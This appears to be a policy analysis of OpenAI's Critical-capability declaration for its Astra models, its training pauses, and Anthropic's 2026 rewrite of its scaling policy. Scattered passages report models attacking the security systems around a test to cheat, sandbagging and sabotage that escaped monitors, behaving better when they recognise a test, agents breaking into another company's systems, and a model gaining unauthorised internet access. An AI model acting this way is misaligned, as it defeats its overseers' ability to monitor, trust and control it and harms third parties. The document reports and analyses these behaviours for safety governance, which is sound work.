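OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

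However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the original Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without showing it. METR raised the same worry about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A score of zero is good news, but it doesn't establish how Astra would behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

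The monitoring has a related weakness, because it depends largely on the reasoning a model writes down before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked for evasion, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

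GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring even better in some tests. A safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning may therefore work less well on each new model, whereas a classifier for weapons questions can at least be retrained on new attacks. OpenAI finished this safeguard quickly but can't assume it will still be adequate for the next model.

Outsiders have examined part of the system. OpenAI had external testers try to jailbreak Astra before its release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

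In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations deep access to its models, code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire will study models during training. These reviews could reveal a safeguard that is documented but largely not implemented, but OpenAI arranged them after it had judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra.

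### How much delay the threshold caused

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, and the large training run was on hold for at least 10 of those days. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra would otherwise have come out earlier. Some of the testing in that period would also have happened anyway, so 27 days is best taken as an upper estimate of the release delay after 7 August.

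It would also be wrong to charge all of it to the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, and it restored this work piece by piece. Several pauses then overlapped:

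| Work that OpenAI stopped | From | Until | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | July | resumed in stages | Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | about 4 August or earlier | 18 August or earlier | the incident and the evidence about Astra |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | 18 August or earlier | 28 August | the incident and the evidence about Astra |
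| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | resumed in stages | possible Critical level |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October | a second incident |

On 18 August, OpenAI described its two-week pause as over, so the pause must have begun by about 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The pause can't have been a response to that conclusion, although early test results may have played a part. OpenAI later wrote that it paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems.

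OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. It also linked the strictest security, and the monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, directly to the possibility that the model was Critical. Of the causes of the delay, these two measures are the most clearly tied to the threshold, but OpenAI hasn't said how many days they added.

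The incident may have shortened the delay that the threshold alone would have caused, because OpenAI had already begun to isolate its research systems when the results on Astra came in. Without the incident, it might have started that work only on 7 August. The incident therefore served some of the purpose of early preparation, but it did much more damage than preparing early would have done.

In the worked example, crossing the threshold would cost a developer $1 billion in total if it faced a four-week delay and the same $100 million to build the safeguards and $100 million to run them. It would declare its model over the threshold if it thought the probability was above 25 percent, compared with 55 percent for the unprepared developer and 2.5 percent for one that has everything ready. The figures are illustrative and don't estimate OpenAI's losses, which it has described only as "great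 cost and delays to frontier research".

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences with teams of its own agents and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

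The incident happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements, so the August safeguards had been insufficient, at least for research. OpenAI's standard for Critical covers both the research environment and the released Astra, though the incident doesn't show that the protections around the released model had failed. If OpenAI had needed an outside body to certify its research environment before restarting, the August pause might have lasted longer, and the September pause might not have been needed.

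OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that it needed more time to meet its safety standards and that its new requirements slow the release of models. Neither this decision nor the September pause depended on a model crossing a new capability threshold. OpenAI evidently stops work for other reasons, so it is harder to treat the August pause as proof that the threshold worked.

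### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, meaning a full argument, based on evidence, about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because new abilities make a model's behaviour hard to predict. The company's first guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation, and it was still writing a framework to make them official.

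The proposal resembles Anthropic's affirmative case, but Anthropic wrote its reports about finished models, while OpenAI would have to write its documentation before continuing training. A developer that hadn't written the documentation would therefore lose training time. Because the requirement would cover every frontier training run, a developer would gain nothing by judging a model to be just below a threshold.

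OpenAI soon applied a version of the idea to itself. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. If Control Room fails, no job can continue.

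A job can't generate any model output without an approved case, so staff can't easily postpone writing one. But the software checks only that someone has approved the case, so the protection depends on the quality of that approval. OpenAI still approves its own cases, with possible review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee. If writing cases becomes routine, they could end up describing whatever protections a team already uses.

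OpenAI's leaders later proposed a rule for the whole industry. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wanted companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to exceed a set capability limit. OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

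OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A number leaves less room for lenient interpretation than a phrase such as "many hardened systems". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

A company just below a perplexity limit could make its model more capable by other means, much as French firms with 49 employees had their staff work longer hours. The other evaluations OpenAI proposed alongside perplexity would have to catch such gains. Outsiders also can't check the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

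### Why OpenAI declared Astra Critical

One interpretation is that OpenAI accepted a heavy burden because its framework required it to. Under the framework, a model must defeat many hardened systems to reach the Critical level, but the expert assessments OpenAI described in September covered one browser and one operating system. A developer looking to avoid that burden could have called this evidence promising but insufficient.

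OpenAI's competitors were not slowing down in the same way either. Anthropic said its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless warned the public on 7 August, before it had finished the safeguards and probably before it knew how long they would take.

The other interpretation is that the declaration was manageable for OpenAI. It had most of the misuse protections already, it was already rebuilding its research security after the Hugging Face incident, and it could withhold the functions that were hardest to protect. There was no written standard for Critical, so OpenAI also decided for itself which safeguards would be enough. It made the formal finding only when it was satisfied that they were sufficient, two days before the release.

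The second reading explains the declaration of 1 September better, since by then OpenAI had little left to lose by making it. The warning of 7 August is better evidence for the first reading, although it was less damaging to OpenAI than it would normally have been because some research was already on hold. After a widely reported break-in by its own agents, OpenAI would also have suffered badly if outsiders had discovered that it was hiding a still more dangerous model. In the terms of the worked example, the incident reduced the extra loss from admitting the danger and raised H, the loss from saying nothing. OpenAI also faced a real legal risk. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

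OpenAI classed its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in AI self-improvement, its first release at that level in the category, and thezvi credited the company for not avoiding the finding. But the framework requires only High-standard security controls for such a model, and OpenAI already needed those for its biology and cyber models. The classification therefore obliged OpenAI to build very little, though the company also strengthened its monitoring.

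Biology may be a harder test. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High, not Critical, but the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's more basic tests showed a slight decline from the previous model and its harder tests showed a small improvement, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large gains. thezvi doubted that the model was Critical but was not confident, and suspected that it had held back because it recognised the tests. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for a Critical biology model and is working through four scenarios to decide what protections such a model would need. If one arrives before OpenAI has specified those protections, the rule to halt will apply again.

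Restricting customers' access, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber functions, would do little to contain a model that reaches the Critical level in AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it can improve AI without people, and the danger comes from its use inside the company. OpenAI would have to limit its own use of the model that could speed up its research the most, and it has not yet specified the safeguards that would let it continue.

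## Security against state attackers and Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite

OpenAI worked out its Critical safeguards in about four weeks. Anthropic's policy pointed towards protecting its model weights against the most capable states, which no company could have done in that time and a company acting alone may never be able to do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping its implied promise to pause and turning the strictest security requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry.

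### What SL4 and SL5 would take

The ASL-3 security that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 did not cover state programmes that single out the company. The top two levels of RAND's scale do. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as security that would protect weights against theft by state-level attackers. SL5 would stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. Besides hacking, a state determined to steal one company's weights can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or wait years for a mistake.

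According to Anthropic, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in a 2024 report and expected it to require help from the national security community. A company can hire more security staff, but it normally can't see classified intelligence about attackers' methods or investigate its employees the way a government investigates people who handle state secrets.

The experiments that Anthropic considered in early 2026 give an idea of what such protection would involve. The candidates in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) include:

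- isolated networks with a few tightly limited remote connections, and physical security to match
- confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a computer is working on it, at every stage of a model's development
- continuing security checks on staff in high-risk roles
- an interface through which everyone, including researchers, would use the models without touching the weights

Measures like these would slow research considerably for as long as they were in place. Researchers at an AI company routinely copy models, connect them to outside tools and install new software, and an isolated network blocks or delays all of that. Karnofsky calls the measures needed against the best-resourced states extreme. He doesn't think a company could adopt them soon and still develop models at high speed. A developer that had SL5 ready would therefore still have a reason to avoid the threshold.

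Two developers, Google DeepMind and now Anthropic, recommend SL4 in their policies, but neither promises to reach it regardless of what its competitors do.

### Preparing for ASL-4 and ASL-5

Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, planning to fill them in as its models approached them. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting the weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps also preventing those programmes from jailbreaking the models. The requirements would apply once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, or could dramatically speed up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing these thresholds within two years.

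Karnofsky saw only two ways to be ready by then. Anthropic could pause AI development, perhaps for years, or it could put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for example by offering its models only in very limited settings. He opposed both unless the rest of the industry did the same, which he thought implausible.

He recalls that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared and the new goals felt daunting and abstract. Staff could try "Hail Marys", long shots that might produce very strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve ordinary security gradually. Gradual improvement made sense only if the requirements didn't apply soon, because either regulation paused the whole industry or AI progress slowed.

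The requirements also affected how the company judged its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either threshold, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would do little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

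The worked example predicts this for a safeguard that nobody can build, but it covers only the judgement about capability. Karnofsky adds that the judgement about safeguards is under the same pressure, since a developer can avoid the pause by judging either one too leniently.

He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. His account is the most direct evidence that the avoidance incentive exists inside an AI company, but he has a financial interest in the company and used his recollection to argue for a rewrite he had led. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, similarly wrote that the original approach "has distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics". But Thomas also supported the rewrite, and neither man described a particular decision that outsiders could check.

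Anthropic's own announcement gives other reasons. The company still couldn't tell whether its models had crossed some thresholds, especially in biology, where laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such uncertain evidence made a weak case for action. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone.

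### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language.

The commitment had always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace from the first version. That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was on the way to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

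The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, at two thresholds:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of its models; policy recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats | A strong argument that well-resourced attackers can't reliably jailbreak or steal models, probably with security around SL4 |
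| Automated research in key fields, starting with AI | Long-shot security projects, monitoring of its AI development, tests of its models' goals, and a Risk Report that an outsider reviews | The same argument extended to top-tier states, probably with security around SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but changed how it decides whether to adopt stronger ones. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy set a high requirement, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match it. The new policy sets a lower requirement, and Anthropic will adopt stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor whose safeguards are demonstrably more effective, if it can do so at a comparable cost.

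Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Critics had accused it of doing something similar in May 2025, when it narrowed the rule on insiders. In the 2026 rewrite, it published the gap between its own plans and its recommendations, and promised to discuss it in its Risk Reports.

The rewrite greatly weakens Anthropic's incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed one of the higher thresholds, because it removes most of what that declaration used to require, including having to stop. A developer in this position has little reason to hide the danger, but the people exposed to it are no safer unless the declaration leads somebody else to act.

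Later versions have kept this structure, and SL4 remains a recommendation. Version 3.1, from April, made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it considers it appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had reworded both thresholds. A model now reaches the weapons threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. It reaches the research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

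The 2026 rewrite ended Anthropic's voluntary promise to stop, but the company is still subject to at least one similar rule as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice.

### Progress on the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap is Anthropic's replacement for the old requirements as a way of making staff prepare. Anthropic (2026) publishes dated goals and logs every change to them, though it redacts some details. It says that it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. After the update of 19 October 2026, the main goals stood as follows:

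| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Report internally on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted it as met on 8 July |
| Mock up an extremely secure research environment, first phase | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
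| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bounty programme does | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |
| Record all critical AI development and have AI check the records | 1 January 2027 | Open |
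| Strengthen ordinary security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with goals added |

The clearest success concerns misuse. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways past its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the human participants in its bounty programme. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programme took weeks or months. Anthropic did the comparison itself and has promised a fuller account. If the result holds up, the company can find weaknesses in a new classifier much sooner.

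The project closest to SL5 is the mock-up of a research environment under extreme security. In May, Anthropic postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months and moved its staff to ordinary security work, which it thought would do more good. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

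By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real types of work in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had also studied the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need, and begun to introduce some of them. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but gave no date. Anthropic hasn't published its productivity measurements, so outsiders still can't estimate how much this kind of security would slow day-to-day work.

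The other project checks that Claude's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now attaches a cryptographic signature to all its internal Claude traffic, and the system has caught one rare, harmless fault. The check could reveal an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the weights.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, not to reach SL4. If the capability arrives that early, Anthropic will have a model that it thinks calls for roughly SL4 security while it is still working on ordinary weaknesses.

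### Whether a goal needs a penalty

Karnofsky supports the Roadmap because he thinks a target must be both ambitious and achievable, as he thinks the jailbreak goal was. Anthropic set the ASL-4 and ASL-5 goals by asking in the abstract what would make the risk low, not what the company could achieve. In 2023, he had expected companies to object to any goal they couldn't achieve. He compares this to running, where someone trying for a personal record over five kilometres will run faster than someone trying for a world record.

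He also doubts that the threat of a pause was the main incentive, and gives more credit to the goal being public and official. A missed Roadmap goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He admits that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training new models, and that it is unclear whether it will be enough.

Thezvi worries that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions without the prospect of having to stop. He thinks public aspirations make success more likely but hardly bind a company that later changes its mind. Public anger at broken promises gave the old commitments force, and he thinks Anthropic has treated that anger as a reason to stop making such commitments. In a second post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepts that a developer can't know all its red lines in advance, but considers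 it a bad sign if the developer can't name any.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a research project on security against states costs $500 million, and that if it fails the developer must pause for a year and lose $10.4 billion. The project is worth the money if its chance of success is above about 5 percent. If the developer instead faces no pause and loses only $1 billion in reputation for missing a public goal, the project needs a 50 percent chance of success. Removing the pause most weakens the case for projects that are unlikely to succeed, and SL5 seems to need such projects.

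But the threat works only if people inside the company believe it. If managers think there is a 10 percent chance that the company would stop for a year, the expected loss is about $1 billion, no more than the loss from embarrassment in the other case. So the dispute depends largely on how seriously Anthropic's staff took the promise to pause.

People at Anthropic seem to have disagreed about whether the policy committed the company to pausing. Habryka, who had also questioned Anthropic's weight security, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He says some told him they aimed to withstand state-backed hacking and were ready to pause if they couldn't. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, had argued publicly that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that the security conditions alone could trigger a pause. After the rewrite, he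 said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Karnofsky never saw a voluntary pause as a main purpose of such policies, and Habryka credits him with consistently saying so.

The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic started its two long-shot projects after it had dropped the pause, whereas Karnofsky remembers people thinking such projects were probably wasteful while the pause was still in force. This counts against the prediction that preparation would collapse. But the company postponed the more important project within five weeks. Anthropic may have been right that ordinary security deserved the staff more, as Karnofsky had also suggested, but the new policy attached no consequences to postponing the project. The policy is less than a year old, so it is too early to judge.

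Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because admitting those risks in a Risk Report will attract less scrutiny than breaking a promise to pause would have. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. Chris Painter of METR worries that danger could now grow gradually, without any single moment that causes alarm.

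Williams and Freund nevertheless became more favourable after studying the new policy. They saw three courses open to Anthropic:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which in the company's view would cost it its ability to do safety research
- keep the promise but use the exception, which would reward the company for arguing that it added little to the overall risk
- drop the promise openly and explain why

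They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thought Anthropic should still be held accountable for making a promise that people relied on.

Anthropic could have kept some penalty without promising results it couldn't guarantee. Williams and Freund suggest committing to minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. A company can keep a promise to put 50 people on a problem even if nobody knows whether they will solve it. Such a promise would also have made the May postponement a visible breach, or forced Anthropic to find the staff for ordinary security elsewhere. For safeguards that nobody can yet build, promises about effort look more useful than a threatened pause or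 an aspiration.

### What is left when no company can build the safeguard alone

RAND's conclusion makes government help the obvious course for SL5. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that one company could not put in place alone. In February 2026 it reported that government action had been slow and that policymakers were prioritizing competitiveness and growth.

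Karnofsky has noticed that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do. No developer has SL5, so a law requiring it is unlikely, even though companies can't act alone here. Governments could still help without a law, for instance by vetting key staff or sharing intelligence about attackers. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has. Anthropic has since set itself two more policy goals, a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies by 15 December 2026 and one on controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. For the second, it may instead publish its reasons for not making a proposal.

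Developers could share the cost of designing secure facilities, though each would still have to change how its own staff work. An agreement among them might help more by reducing the range of attackers they must defend against. Anthropic recommends protecting against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, so members of the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. If a powerful state joined and kept its word, every developer could meet the standard with less security. But members would have to trust a state whose hackers they can't reliably detect.

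A joint wait would also cost each company less than waiting alone. In the worked example, a wait of 19 weeks was enough to make an unprepared developer keep quiet about a model it knew was dangerous. If half of its $200 million weekly loss came from customers leaving for competitors, and the competitors had to wait too, it would take a wait of 38 weeks to have the same effect. That is still far less than the years Karnofsky thinks SL5-type security might take.

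Restricting a model's release makes it easier to guard, because the model can run on a few machines in an isolated building instead of in several companies' data centres. Anthropic's plan to run models in isolated environments is a step in this direction. But to protect a model from theft, the developer has to restrict the whole model, not just a few functions as OpenAI did with Astra, and so loses most of the income from it.

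Thezvi and others argue that Anthropic's leaders helped create the lack of political will that the company now cites, by rarely describing the danger with proper urgency. They say a company that believes it can't make its next model safe should say so loudly and campaign for everyone to stop. Williams and Freund also think a pause by Anthropic could have been a credible warning and prompted others to act.

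Karnofsky expects the opposite in present conditions. He thinks a company that stopped on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist, and that some competitors would use the pause to raise money and hire. The leader in a race is also better placed to propose a truce than a company that has dropped out. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone and has written them down privately, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a public commitment.

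He also wrote that he didn't believe any leading company would pause significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses six months later are only weak evidence against this. They lasted days or weeks because OpenAI was waiting for safeguards that its own engineers could build, whereas SL5 might require a pause of several years.
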